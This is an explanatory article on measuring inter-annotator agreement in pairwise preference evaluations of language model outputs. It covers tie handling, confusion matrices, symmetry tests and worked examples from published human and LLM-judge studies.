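# Inter-annotator agreement in pairwise preference evaluation of language model outputs

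## What is a pairwise preference evaluation, and what counts as agreement?

A pairwise preference evaluation compares two systems by their answers to the same prompts. For each prompt, an annotator reads both answers and names the better one or reports no preference. The annotator may be a person or another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins under a stated rule for ties. Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators who independently judge the same pairs of answers make the same judgments.

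Pairwise comparison is much older than language models. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, trace it to L. L. Thurstone's 1927 paper on comparative judgment. It appeals to evaluators today because much of what language models write has no single right answer to check against. People can still say which of two summaries they prefer, and many evaluators consider such relative judgments more consistent than scores on a scale. Something similar seems to hold for LLM judges. In the experiments of *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), when judges scored answers one at a time, their reliability had a ceiling that adding more items could not raise. The ceiling largely disappeared when the judges compared answers in pairs.

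### One comparison from start to finish

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, evaluated a small Arabic–English model meant to answer questions in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. They trained one version (X) on general-purpose data and another (Y) on the same data plus about 2,800 example answers that experts had written or approved.

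Both systems answer each of 150 prompts that three senior scholars wrote for the test. The researchers remove the system names and label the two answers A and B, randomly choosing which system gets which label for each prompt. A scholar reads the question and both responses in a spreadsheet row, then picks from a dropdown menu: A is better, B is better, tie, or both fail. Afterwards, if the scholar chose A or B, the researchers look up which system wrote that answer and count the row as a win for it.

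An item is a prompt with its two outputs. An annotator makes a decisive choice by naming one output as better, and records a tie by answering that neither is better.

The annotation guidelines define what "better" means. Sencar and colleagues list criteria in rough order of priority, from factual correctness and consistency with the framework down to overall usefulness, and tell assessors to ignore formatting marks. Boubdir and colleagues used much simpler items. One prompt asks for a sentence with the words "kitchen", "sit" and "table", and the two completions are "A man sits at a table in a kitchen" and "The kitchen sits at the table". Their guidelines put fulfilment of the task first, then grammar, then whether the sentence makes sense, and allow for personal taste only after that. Two annotators who choose A under these different guidelines have therefore judged it by different criteria.

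### Hidden names and random placement

An annotator who knows which company built a model may judge the company instead of the answer, so most protocols hide the models' names. Arena, a public website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two models, shows the names only after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the rankings. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also removes formatting that could identify the model, where possible, and stores the key linking labels to models separately.

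Placement needs the same care, because some annotators favour an output for its position on the screen. If X were always on the left, this position bias would look like a preference for X. The effect can be large. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that when only one order is used, the bias of its LLM judges is 1.23 times the median difference the evaluation is meant to detect. Random placement makes the bias favour X and Y about equally often, so it roughly cancels in the total but remains in the individual items.

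Researchers can ask an LLM judge to compare the same pair of outputs twice, reversing their order the second time. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) did this for 500 items and counted a win only when the judge chose the same system both times. It counted every other combination as a tie, so the ties include items where the judge switched its choice with the order as well as items where it judged the outputs equal.

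Measured agreement also depends on whether all annotators see the outputs in the same random order. Two annotators who always click left will agree on every item if they share an order, but will choose different systems on about half the items if the order is randomized separately for each of them. Position bias can therefore look like agreement when the order is shared. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) shuffled the order for each human annotator and coded every verdict as the model whose answer the annotator preferred, or as a tie. This coding is essential because two clicks on "left" may be votes for different systems.

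### Answer formats

Most current evaluations use one of four formats. Once the labels are matched to the systems they stand for, each format reduces to at most three possible answers.

| Format | Answers on offer | Reduction to X, Y or tie |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | X better; Y better | None needed; ties cannot occur |
| Three options | X better; Y better; tie | None needed |
| Four options | X better; Y better; both good; both bad | "Both good" and "both bad" become ties |
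| Five points | X much better; X slightly better; tie; Y slightly better; Y much better | "Much" and "slightly" better merge into a win |

Forced choice produces a preference whether or not the annotator has one. Casu and colleagues gave LLM judges a template that offers only the answers A and B, and the judges returned a tie in 7 of 75,766 verdicts. In the same study, human annotators judging different items could choose a tie and did so 23% of the time. A strict ranking also forces a preference. The judges in *A Consensus-Based Framework* ranked all the answers to a prompt without ties, so every pair of answers has a winner.

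With four options, annotators can distinguish two good answers from two bad ones, which a single tie option doesn't allow. Sencar and colleagues use "tie" for two answers of comparably high quality and "both fail" for two unsuitable ones. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of synthetic speech in Indian languages, offers "both good" and "both bad". It locks the listener's overall choice before the detailed questions appear. Boubdir and colleagues count both options as ties, whereas *EmoStance* (2026), which tests replies in emotional conversations, keeps them separate and excludes both from its decisive win rates.

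Merging "both good" and "both bad" into a single "tie" answer also affects agreement. If one annotator answers "both good" and another "both bad", they disagree under the four-answer scheme but agree once the two answers are merged. Merging answers can raise agreement but never lower it, so an agreement figure means little unless the reader knows how many possible answers were used to calculate it.

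The five-point format records how strong a preference is. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a commercial language model, describes annotators who could rate either output "much better" or "slightly better", or choose "tie". The company grouped strong and weak preferences when it calculated the win rate. Using the full scale did not change the order of the models, but the finer choices helped annotators feel confident in their answers. Grouping discards information about how far apart two answers are. "X slightly better" and "Y slightly better" are two steps apart on the scale, as are "X much better" and "tie", but after grouping, the first pair becomes a disagreement over which output won, and the second becomes a win and a tie.

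The judgments being compared sometimes use different formats. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an LLM judge used a five-point scale, while human annotators, to keep their task simple, chose between A, B and a tie. Comparing their judgments requires a rule that maps the five grades onto the three choices.

An annotator may also be unable to judge, for instance because an answer is cut off or the subject is unfamiliar. This is different from a tie, and *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark of interface designs made by AI agents, records it separately. Arena, under its name LMArena, tells visitors that they need not vote if they are unsure. If they don't vote, no judgment is recorded for that item.

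### Agreement and disagreement on one item

Two annotators, Ana and Ben, judge the same items and can give one of three answers for each. In each example below, the first system wrote the first sentence.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. On the kitchen item, both pick the man at the table, which counts as a match. If they match on eight items out of ten, raw agreement is 80%. Two ties also count as a match, but a tie and a preference for one output do not.

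A tie disagreement occurs when one annotator answers "tie" and the other picks one of the completions. Another prompt from Boubdir and colleagues asks for a sentence with "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". The completions are "A girl in a swimsuit jumps into a pool" and "Jumping into a swimming pool without a swimsuit is a bad idea". Ana answers "tie" because both sentences make sense and use all the words. Ben picks the first because he finds it more natural.

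In a strong disagreement, the two annotators prefer different outputs. For example, given the words "cart", "road" and "ride", the two outputs are "A man riding a cart down a road" and "A man riding a horse and cart down a road". Ana prefers the first because it adds nothing to the words given. Ben prefers the second because carts need horses. Casu and colleagues call a strong disagreement a reversal, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* calls it a "hard" disagreement.

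With three answers available, every item falls into exactly one of these classes, so the three shares add up to 100%. Under forced choice there are no ties and every disagreement is a strong one, so an evaluation can show more strong disagreement than another just because its annotators could not choose a tie. Raw agreement also includes matches expected by chance, which statistics such as kappa try to correct for.

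### Why several annotators judge the same item

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) defines the quantity that a comparison estimates as the probability that a randomly sampled evaluator prefers one system to the other, excluding ties. This probability depends on the population of annotators and the protocol. One person's answer on one item is a single sample, which is not enough to tell whether the person saw a clear difference, followed personal taste or clicked the wrong button.

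Measuring agreement requires at least two annotators to judge the same items, however many items the evaluation has. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) includes designs with and without this overlap. Three annotators independently scored the stories in the same 50 pairs, so their agreement can be measured. In a separate preference study of 30 pairs, only one annotator judged each pair, using a five-level scale, so inter-annotator agreement on those preferences cannot be calculated.

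Sencar and colleagues had all three scholars judge every item. For their significance test, they used the majority answer on each prompt and dropped prompts on which the scholars gave three different answers. For the win rates, they counted every individual judgment, including dissenting ones.

### Agreement is not correctness

Two annotators can agree because they share a bias. In the evaluation by Sencar and colleagues, Y's answers averaged 340 words and X's 152, and Y tended to win when its answer was longer by a wider margin. The scholars may have rewarded length itself, or the fuller reasoning that the guidelines asked for, which takes more words. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the two. If all three scholars favoured long answers, they would agree more often for that reason alone, and their agreement would not show that the longer answers were better.

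LLM judges can also share a bias. Casu and colleagues rewrote answers in an emotional tone, which should not affect which answer is better, and had six judges compare the pairs again. Most verdicts stayed the same, but 97% of those that changed moved away from the emotional version, and this pattern held across all six judges. Judges that shift in the same direction on the same items still agree with each other.

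Adding a fabricated citation to an answer had a similar effect, and 89% of the changed verdicts went against that answer. Casu and colleagues count these changes as a failure of robustness, but under the guidelines of Sencar and colleagues, an invented reference is one of the most serious errors an answer can contain, and an assessor who spotted one would be right to mark the answer down. Whether a tendency that assessors share is a bias therefore depends on the standard for judging answers, which agreement between assessors cannot establish.

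Annotators can disagree without either of them having made a mistake. *EmoStance* treats its results as evidence of preference and does not assume that only one reply is correct, since one reader may reasonably want comfort where another wants encouragement.

### Three questions that go by the name of agreement

Whether annotators agree with each other is a question about different annotators and the same items. The definitions above answer it item by item.

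Test-retest consistency is how often an annotator repeats their own earlier answers. Casu and colleagues measure it by asking an LLM judge about the same item twice under identical conditions. The second answer can differ because the judge's output involves random sampling. Human annotators have to be asked again late enough that they no longer remember their first answers. A consistent annotator may still be using a poor standard. For example, one who always picks the longer output will repeat every answer but may disagree with everyone else.

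Two groups of annotators agree on a ranking when their vote totals put the models in the same order. *FigmaEval* measures this separately from agreement on individual votes, by counting the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders. Sencar and colleagues also distinguish agreement on single prompts from the overall preference for a model.

Two annotators can prefer the same system overall while disagreeing on most individual items. Suppose Ana prefers system X on items 1 to 6 and system Y on items 7 to 10, while Ben prefers Y on items 1 to 4 and X on items 5 to 10. Both prefer X by six to four, but they agree only on items 5 and 6, so their raw agreement is 20%. When the systems are close, annotators can also agree on almost every item and still prefer different systems overall. If Ana prefers X by six to five on eleven items and Ben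 prefers Y by six to five, they may differ on only one item, which gives a raw agreement of 91%.

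## How do you read a confusion matrix of two annotators' choices?

A confusion matrix counts how often two annotators gave each combination of answers. In Matrix A, an invented example, Ana and Ben judged the same 200 items, again choosing between X, Y and a tie. The rows show Ana's answers and the columns show Ben's.

| Matrix A | Ben: X | Ben: tie | Ben: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: X | 60 | 14 | 12 | 86 |
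| Ana: tie | 18 | 20 | 10 | 48 |
| Ana: Y | 8 | 16 | 42 | 66 |
| Total | 86 | 50 | 64 | 200 |

Every item adds one to exactly one cell. If Ana prefers X and Ben answers "tie", the item adds one to the cell in the first row and second column, which has a total of 14.

### Reading the cells and the totals

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows where the annotators agree. Both prefer X on 60 items, both answer "tie" on 20 and both prefer Y on 42. Raw agreement is therefore 122 out of 200, or 61%.

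The top-right and bottom-left corners hold the strong disagreements. Ana prefers X and Ben prefers Y on 12 items, and the reverse is true on 8, for a total of 20 items, or 10%. The four cells that share a side with the centre cell hold the tie disagreements, where only one annotator chose a tie. These total 14 + 18 + 10 + 16 = 58 items, or 29%.

This reading only works if "tie" is listed between the two systems. Software that sorts the labels alphabetically puts them in the order A, B, tie. The off-diagonal corners then hold cases where one annotator chose a tie and the other chose system A, and the opposite choices are next to the diagonal, so it helps to check the label order before reading a published matrix.

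The totals describe each annotator separately. Ana chose X 86 times, "tie" 48 times and Y 66 times, and Ben's totals are 86, 50 and 64. They gave each answer almost the same number of times, and both chose X on about 20 more items than Y. But Ben chose X on only 60 of the 86 items where Ana did.

You can still infer something about the cells from two annotators' totals when those totals differ. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three computer science students compared 100 pairs of solutions to mathematical problems. One student answered "equally good" or "equally bad" 53 times and another 41 times, so on at least 12 items the first student called a tie where the second named a winner. These two students disagreed on 22 items once the two kinds of tie were merged, so more than half of their disagreements were of this type.

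### Percentages of the table, a row or a column

Many published matrices show percentages instead of counts. Turning counts into percentages is called normalisation, and the result depends on which total goes underneath. Take the 16 items on which Ana preferred Y and Ben answered "tie":

| Divide 16 by | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 items | 8% | How common this combination is |
| Ana's 66 choices of Y | 24% | How often Ben answers "tie" when Ana prefers Y |
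| Ben's 50 ties | 32% | How often Ana prefers Y when Ben answers "tie" |

Raw agreement, strong disagreement and tie disagreement are all shares of the whole table, so a reader needs the row totals as well as the row percentages to calculate them. In Matrix A, the row percentages on the diagonal are 70%, 42% and 64%. Their plain average is 58%, while raw agreement is 61%, because the plain average gives Ana's 48 ties as much weight as her 86 choices of X.

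Row percentages are better for showing which of Ana's answers Ben tends to share. When Ana prefers X, Ben does too on 70% of the items. When she answers "tie", he agrees on only 42% and prefers X on 38%.

The choice between rows and columns matters most when one annotator serves as the reference. Li and colleagues also tested a program that flags responses in which a model declines to answer. Out of 100 responses, the program flagged 43, a majority of three people flagged 33, and both flagged 30. The people therefore confirmed 70% of the program's flags (30 of 43, its precision), and the program caught 91% of theirs (30 of 33, its recall).

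The row percentages in Matrix A show how often Ben gave each answer when Ana gave a particular one. Calling them Ben's accuracy would assume that Ana is right, but neither annotator is the reference.

### Is the disagreement lopsided?

Each cell off the diagonal has a mirror cell on the other side, where the two annotators' choices are swapped. The 14 items on which Ana prefers X and Ben answers "tie" mirror the 18 on which Ben prefers X and Ana answers "tie". If the two annotators apply the same standard and differ only through random error, mirror cells should have roughly equal counts. A large gap means the annotators differ systematically. For example, one of them might call more ties or lean towards one system.

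Bowker's test of symmetry checks all the mirror pairs at once. For each pair, it squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i<j} \frac{(n_{ij}-n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij}+n_{ji}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the count in row $i$ and column $j$. For Matrix A this gives

$$\frac{(14-18)^2}{32} + \frac{(12-8)^2}{20} + \frac{(10-16)^2}{26} = 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.4 \approx 2.7$$

The test has three degrees of freedom, one for each mirror pair. If the true matrix were symmetric, chance would produce a value of 2.7 or more about 44% of the time, and the usual 5% threshold is about 7.8. Matrix A therefore gives no evidence of asymmetry. But with only 78 disagreements, the test could easily miss a modest asymmetry.

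Comparing the totals can't replace this test, because differences between mirror cells can cancel. Ana and Ben each chose X 86 times, although none of the mirror cells match. Ana chose X 14 + 12 = 26 times when Ben didn't, and Ben chose X 18 + 8 = 26 times when Ana didn't.

### An annotator who overuses ties

Suppose Ben still leans the same way on every item but now wants a bigger difference before he names a winner, so half of his decisive choices in each cell become ties.

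| Matrix A, cautious Ben | Ben: X | Ben: tie | Ben: Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: X | 30 | 50 | 6 | 86 |
| Ana: tie | 9 | 34 | 5 | 48 |
| Ana: Y | 4 | 41 | 21 | 66 |
| Total | 43 | 125 | 32 | 200 |

Ben's column of ties grows, while the total in Ana's row of ties stays at 48. Bowker's statistic rises from 2.7 to 57, and nearly all of it comes from the cells that involve a tie. If Ana had become equally cautious, her row of ties would have grown too, and the test might have found nothing, because it detects only differences between annotators, not shared habits.

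Raw agreement drops from 61% to 42.5%, and strong disagreement drops from 10% to 5%. Among items where both annotators made a decisive choice, they named opposite winners 16% of the time before the change (20 of 122) and after it (10 of 61), so the drop in strong disagreement does not mean they agree better on winners.

Real annotators differ a lot in how often they call ties. In the aesthetic comparisons of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and annotators with higher tie rates agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. That may be right, but a cautious annotator like Ben would also agree less with the group, even though he can tell which output is better as well as anyone else.

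A gap in tie rates also limits raw agreement. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports human tie rates of about 40% and LLM judge tie rates from 13% to 47%. If people call 40% of items ties and a judge calls only 13% ties, they must disagree on at least 27% of items. Their raw agreement therefore cannot exceed about 73%, however well the judge picks winners.

When one annotator is treated as the reference, the matrix shows whether the other declares too many ties or too few. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) compares listeners' ratings of speech systems with the ratings that six automatic models predict, and turns both into wins, ties and losses. One of the models, NISQA, predicted a winner where listeners had a tie in 20.6% of cases, and a tie where listeners had a winner in only 4.0%, so it separated the systems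 much too often. Across all six models, opposite verdicts made up at most 7.6% of cases, while disagreements over ties made up between 20.8% and 40.4%. These figures compare whole systems, so opposite verdicts may not be as rare on individual items.

### The same raw agreement with different disagreements

Matrix B has the same diagonal as Matrix A.

| Matrix B | Ben: X | Ben: tie | Ben: Y | Total |
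|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: X | 60 | 5 | 30 | 95 |
| Ana: tie | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Ana: Y | 28 | 5 | 42 | 75 |
| Total | 93 | 30 | 77 | 200 |

Raw agreement is again 122 out of 200, or 61%. But the corners now hold 58 items and the tie cells hold 20, so strong disagreement is 29% and tie disagreement is 10%, the reverse of Matrix A. When both annotators name a winner, they disagree on 36% of the items, compared with 16% in Matrix A. Reporting only the 61% hides this difference, which matters because changing a choice from X to Y moves the result twice as far as changing it from X to a tie.

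Matrix B is also almost perfectly symmetric. Bowker's statistic is 0.07 because the corner counts, 30 and 28, nearly match and the other mirror cells are equal. Symmetry only means that disagreements are equally common in both directions, so a symmetric matrix can still contain many of them.

In an experiment in *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), one LLM judge assessed 500 items under two output formats, with the same prompt and random seed. It wrote its verdict inside a small structured record in one format and as a bare symbol in the other. The judge named opposite winners on 149 items (30%), almost exactly the share in Matrix B. But 146 of those verdicts moved from A to B and only 3 from B to A. That mirror pair alone contributes about 137 to Bowker's statistic.

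So the format shifted the judge's verdicts in one direction, whereas the corners of Matrix B suggest two people who disagree item by item. Jha traced the shift to the text of the record. When he supplied that text in advance and took the judge's most likely next symbol as its verdict, the verdict matched the original on 94.6% of items.

### Answers recorded by side of the screen

A confusion matrix can be wrong, for example, because the data file records choices as "left" and "right" and nobody converts these into the names of the systems. The size of the error depends on whether the annotators saw the outputs in the same order.

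If Ana and Ben saw the responses in the same random order, the three shares stay the same. Two votes for X are still two votes for the same side, so raw agreement in Matrix A stays at 61%. But the totals no longer show which system each annotator prefers. X appears on the left about half the time, so Ana's 86 choices of X and 66 choices of Y become about 76 for each side.

If each annotator saw the outputs in a separate random order, the shares are wrong as well. In Matrix A, Ana and Ben choose the same system on 102 items. On about half of these, the chosen system appears on opposite sides of their screens, so about 51 matches look like strong disagreements. About 10 of the 20 real strong disagreements look like matches. Raw agreement falls to about 40%, and strong disagreement triples to about 30%.

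*JudgeProfile* (2026), which tabulates individual verdicts from language models and people, avoids the problem by labeling responses A and B as in the original dataset. It also uses different symbols for a human abstention and an LLM judge's tie. Merging the two would inflate the middle row or column.

Side coding is useful for detecting position bias. Li and colleagues placed pairs of solutions in random order and had a language model compare them. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, it chose the first solution 43.7% of the time and the second 46.2%. This gap of about 250 pairs is larger than chance would usually produce, so the model probably leaned slightly towards the second position. Li and colleagues read the near-equality as evidence that the random swaps had worked, but random swaps do not remove a judge's own position bias. They rely on repeated votes by the model to handle any such bias.

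### Many annotators in one table

When there are more than two annotators, researchers often pool every pair into a single matrix. *Pothen* (2026), which tests whether AI models can tell where cultural objects come from, did this with yes-or-no labels from people. It combined annotators A and B, B and C, and A and C, and called the members of each pair "first" and "second". The paper notes that neither is the ground truth and calculates percentages from the whole table.

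In a pooled table, the rows show the choices of whichever annotator happened to be listed first in the file. If an annotator who often chooses "tie" is always listed first, the counts in the middle (tie) row go up. If the same person is always listed second, the counts in the middle column go up instead. Neither pattern is evidence about first annotators as a group, because the order in the file is arbitrary.

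The remedy is to count each pair of annotators in both orders and halve the result, which replaces every off-diagonal cell with the average of itself and its mirror image. Applied to Matrix A, this gives:

| Matrix A, made symmetric | X | Tie | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 16 | 10 | 86 |
| Tie | 16 | 20 | 13 | 49 |
| Y | 10 | 13 | 42 | 65 |
| Total | 86 | 49 | 65 | 200 |

Raw agreement is still 61%, strong disagreement 10% and tie disagreement 29%. Bowker's statistic is now zero by construction, so running the test on this table would be pointless.

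Pooling causes other problems. Three annotators form three pairs, so 200 items produce 600 entries, but those entries are not independent. An item with five annotators contributes ten pairs, so it counts more than an item with three unless the analyst corrects for it.

A pooled table can also hide an unusual annotator. Three students compared solutions for Li and colleagues, and the three pairs of students agreed on 78, 83 and 75 items out of 100. Pooling gives 79% agreement, which hides that the student who chose "tie" least often was in both of the two pairs that agreed least. It makes sense to look at each pair's matrix first.

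When the rows and columns of a confusion matrix stand for real groups, such as experts and crowdworkers, making the table symmetric would erase any systematic difference between them. Jha compared these two groups on 2,885 items where each group was unanimous. The groups gave different answers on 23.6% of the items: they named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one group chose a tie while the other chose a winner.

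Swapping the systems is different from swapping the annotators. NISQA's 20.6% splits equally into 10.3% predicted wins and 10.3% predicted losses, as happens when each pair of speech systems enters the table twice, once in each order. Such a table doesn't distinguish the first system from the second, but it still shows that the automatic model predicts differences where listeners hear none.

### Human votes and GPT-4.1 on Search Arena

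Search Arena is LMArena's voting site for systems that search the web before they answer. Visitors choose A, B, a tie or "both bad". *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compares the human votes with the results of two automatic methods on 5,103 single-question matchups.

In the first method, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads both answers, explains how they differ and names a winner or a tie. In the second, GPT-4.1 lists short facts that a good answer should contain, then checks which of them each answer supports. The answer with the higher score wins, but scores within 0.1 of each other count as a tie.

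A and B stand for different systems in each comparison, so a row labelled "A wins" describes a position and not a system. It therefore loses nothing of interest to combine A with B and ask only whether the method named the same winner as the person. People named a winner 3,475 times (1,714 for A and 1,761 for B):

| Verdict when the person named a winner | GPT-4.1 as judge | Fact counting |
|---|---|---|
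| Same winner | 2,298 (66.1%) | 1,862 (53.6%) |
| Tie | 75 (2.2%) | 796 (22.9%) |
| Opposite winner | 1,102 (31.7%) | 817 (23.5%) |

The other 1,628 human votes were ties, including "both bad". GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25% of all comparisons, or about 217. In 75 of those, the person had named a winner, so GPT-4.1 agreed with about 142 of the human ties and named a winner on the other 1,486 or so.

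Over the whole matrix, raw agreement between GPT-4.1 and the human voters is about 48%, strong disagreement is 22% and tie disagreement is 31%. Among the tie disagreements, there are about 20 items that only the human voter called a tie for every one that only GPT-4.1 did.

This is probably partly due to GPT-4.1's instructions, which were to call a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two bad answers with different mistakes don't fit that description, and GPT-4.1 had no "both bad" option.

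Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues attribute the GPT-4.1 judge's larger number of opposite verdicts to its reluctance to call ties, and the counts support this explanation. When both the person and the method named a winner, GPT-4.1 named the opposite one 32% of the time and fact counting 30%. Fact counting is thus barely better at picking the winner. It has 285 fewer opposite verdicts mainly because it calls ties much more often, and how often depends on the 0.1 threshold the researchers chose.

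The two methods also have similar raw agreement with people. When people called a tie, the fact-counting verdicts split roughly evenly between A, tie and B. That implies about 540 matching ties and raw agreement of about 47%, compared with 48% for the judge. As with Matrices A and B, raw agreement alone doesn't show most of the difference between the methods.

Tie totals also help explain differences between languages. The winner by fact counting was the opposite of the voters' choice on 19% of German questions, a higher share than for any other major language on the site. German voters called the fewest ties, so opposite verdicts were possible on more questions. The researchers also suspect that the method works less well in German.

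Some items in the corners have no obvious winner. For example, one visitor typed only "Potatoes". One answer covered their history and nutritional value, and the other covered varieties and ways of cooking them. The visitor preferred the second answer, but the first won on fact count.

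## Why do opposite choices matter more than disagreements over a tie?

Matrices A and B have the same raw agreement, but Matrix A is stronger evidence about which system is better. One reason is that opposite choices add more noise to the result than disagreements over a tie. Another is that two people who see the outputs in exactly the same way can still disagree over a tie, but they would pick opposite winners only if one of them made a mistake.

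### How much noise each disagreement adds

A choice of X counts as +1, a tie as 0 and a choice of Y as −1. The average score then shows how far X leads, from +1 if X wins every item to −1 if Y does. Two annotators' scores for the same item differ by 0 if they agree, by 1 if only one of them chooses a tie, and by 2 if one chooses X and the other chooses Y.

Variance measures spread by squaring differences. For two scores $a$ and $b$, the sample variance is $(a-b)^2/2$, which is 0.5 for a tie disagreement and 2 for a strong one. Averaging this over all items gives the within-item variance, which measures how much annotators' scores for the same item differ. If $s$ is the share of strong disagreements and $t$ the share of tie disagreements, then

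$$V = \frac{4s + t}{2} = 2s + \frac{t}{2}$$

For Matrix A, this is 2 × 0.10 + 0.29/2, or about 0.35. For Matrix B, it is 2 × 0.29 + 0.10/2 = 0.63. Matrix B's variance is nearly twice as large, although both matrices have a raw agreement of 61%. In Matrix A, strong disagreements make up a quarter of all disagreements but 58% of the variance.

The squares reflect how random differences add up over many items. If Ben's answers replaced Ana's, each tie disagreement would shift the total score by one point and each strong disagreement by two, some up and some down. Because these shifts partly cancel, four tie disagreements in random directions typically change the total by about two points, the same as one strong disagreement.

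The difference affects how many annotators an evaluation needs. If annotators judge independently, averaging the scores of $k$ annotators divides the within-item variance by $k$. Reducing it to 0.17 per item takes two annotators like those in Matrix A, or four like those in Matrix B.

Under forced choice, the variance is $2s$. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a matching result for a single item. If $\mu$ is the average of the +1 and −1 answers in the annotator pool, two annotators drawn at random disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$, which is half the variance of one answer. For example, if 70% of the pool prefers X, then $\mu$ is 0.4 and two annotators choose opposite winners 42% of the time. Some of this disagreement is inconsistency, since people also contradict their own earlier answers. The paper subtracts the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves, which leaves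 the disagreement due to lasting differences between people.

The ratio of four to one depends on placing a tie exactly halfway between X and Y. Casu and colleagues also place it halfway when they compare LLM judges with people, but they do not square the differences. They score a match as 1, a tie disagreement as ½ and a strong disagreement as 0 before correcting for chance. On that scale, Matrix A still has the higher agreement, at 75.5% against 66% for Matrix B. A strong disagreement is the larger difference wherever a tie is placed between X and Y, but raw agreement counts both kinds of disagreement equally.

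### Different thresholds for the same perception

Suppose Ana and Ben both feel that X's output is two points better than Y's on some private scale. Ana names a winner when she sees a difference of at least one point, while Ben needs at least three. Ana therefore chooses X and Ben answers "tie", although they perceive the same difference. No threshold would make Ben choose Y. He would do so only if he saw a difference in Y's favour or selected it by mistake.

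Guidelines that specify how large a difference must be before annotators name a winner could reduce disagreements over ties. They would do little when two annotators both see a large difference but choose opposite outputs, because those annotators disagree about what makes an output better.

Some evidence suggests that ties mark small differences. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined model pairs that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs, but 21.1% among those whose decisive votes were split almost evenly. This fits the threshold explanation, though two models can be evenly matched overall and still give very different answers to a particular prompt.

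A tie disagreement can also hide opposite leanings. When Ben became more cautious in the earlier example, ten strong disagreements became tie disagreements, although he still leaned the opposite way from Ana on all ten items. So a tie disagreement may reflect a shared perception, but it doesn't prove one.

### Recovering the matrix behind the MT-Bench figures

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. On the first turn, these people agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. The paper's better-known finding, that GPT-4 agrees with people more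 than 80% of the time, also excludes ties.

Zheng and colleagues did not publish a confusion matrix for the human votes, but the agreement rates and counts they report are enough to recover its main parts. On the first turn, agreement was 63% with ties (n = 721) and 81% without (n = 479). On the second, it was 67% with ties (n = 707) and 82% without (n = 474).

| Type of pair | Calculation for the first turn | First turn | Second turn |
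|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 81% of 479 | 388 | 389 |
| Both tie | 63% of 721, minus 388 | 66 | 85 |
| Tie disagreement | 721 − 479 − 66 | 176 | 148 |
| Strong disagreement | 479 − 388 | 91 | 85 |
| Total | | 721 | 707 |

On the first turn, people named opposite winners in about 13% of all pairs and disagreed over a tie in 24%. The within-item variance is about 0.37, close to that of Matrix A.

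This reconstruction is based on the assumptions that the counts are pairs of votes and that each percentage is a simple share of those pairs. Zheng and colleagues label the counts as numbers of votes, but they define agreement by drawing two different people who judged the same question. In their example, three votes of A, A and B form three pairs, one of which agrees. Because the published percentages are rounded, the first-turn matrix could contain 89 to 93 strong disagreements and 61 to 71 shared ties.

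Comparing the two turns shows the value of separating ties from winners. Raw agreement is four points higher on the second turn, but about three of those points come from shared ties, and agreement on winners is nearly the same.

Voters were asked on the voting page to use the tie button sparingly, but about 21% of first-turn votes were still ties, based on the reconstructed figures. Without that request, some voters would probably have chosen a tie instead of a winner, and the strong disagreement rate might have been lower.

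Jha used the individual MT-Bench votes to compare the benchmark's authors with the recruited experts. In 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% and disagreed over a tie on 22%. The lower rate of opposite choices is unsurprising, because Jha left out comparisons that split a group, which are probably harder.

### How often real disagreements are about ties

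Casu and colleagues collected human judgments as a reference for their study of diffusion language models as judges. These models refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing it from left to right. Six volunteers compared 120 pairs of answers to 20 prompts. The researchers excluded one volunteer who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, which raises the reported agreement somewhat.

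Among the remaining five, in 63% of disagreements one annotator chose a tie and the other named a winner. When both named a winner, they agreed well, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.59 to 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The fact that 63% of the disagreements involved a tie is only weak evidence that the annotators tended to prefer the same output. If two people each chose a tie 23% of the time, as these annotators did on average, and otherwise picked a winner by coin toss, about 54% of their disagreements would involve a tie. The kappa values are much stronger evidence. The other 37% of the disagreements, where the annotators chose opposite winners, account for about 70% of the within-item variance, because each counts four times as much as a disagreement over a tie.

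It is unknown whether the annotators had different thresholds for calling a tie. The researchers recorded ties but did not ask why annotators chose them, because explaining every pair in writing would have been too much work for unpaid volunteers.

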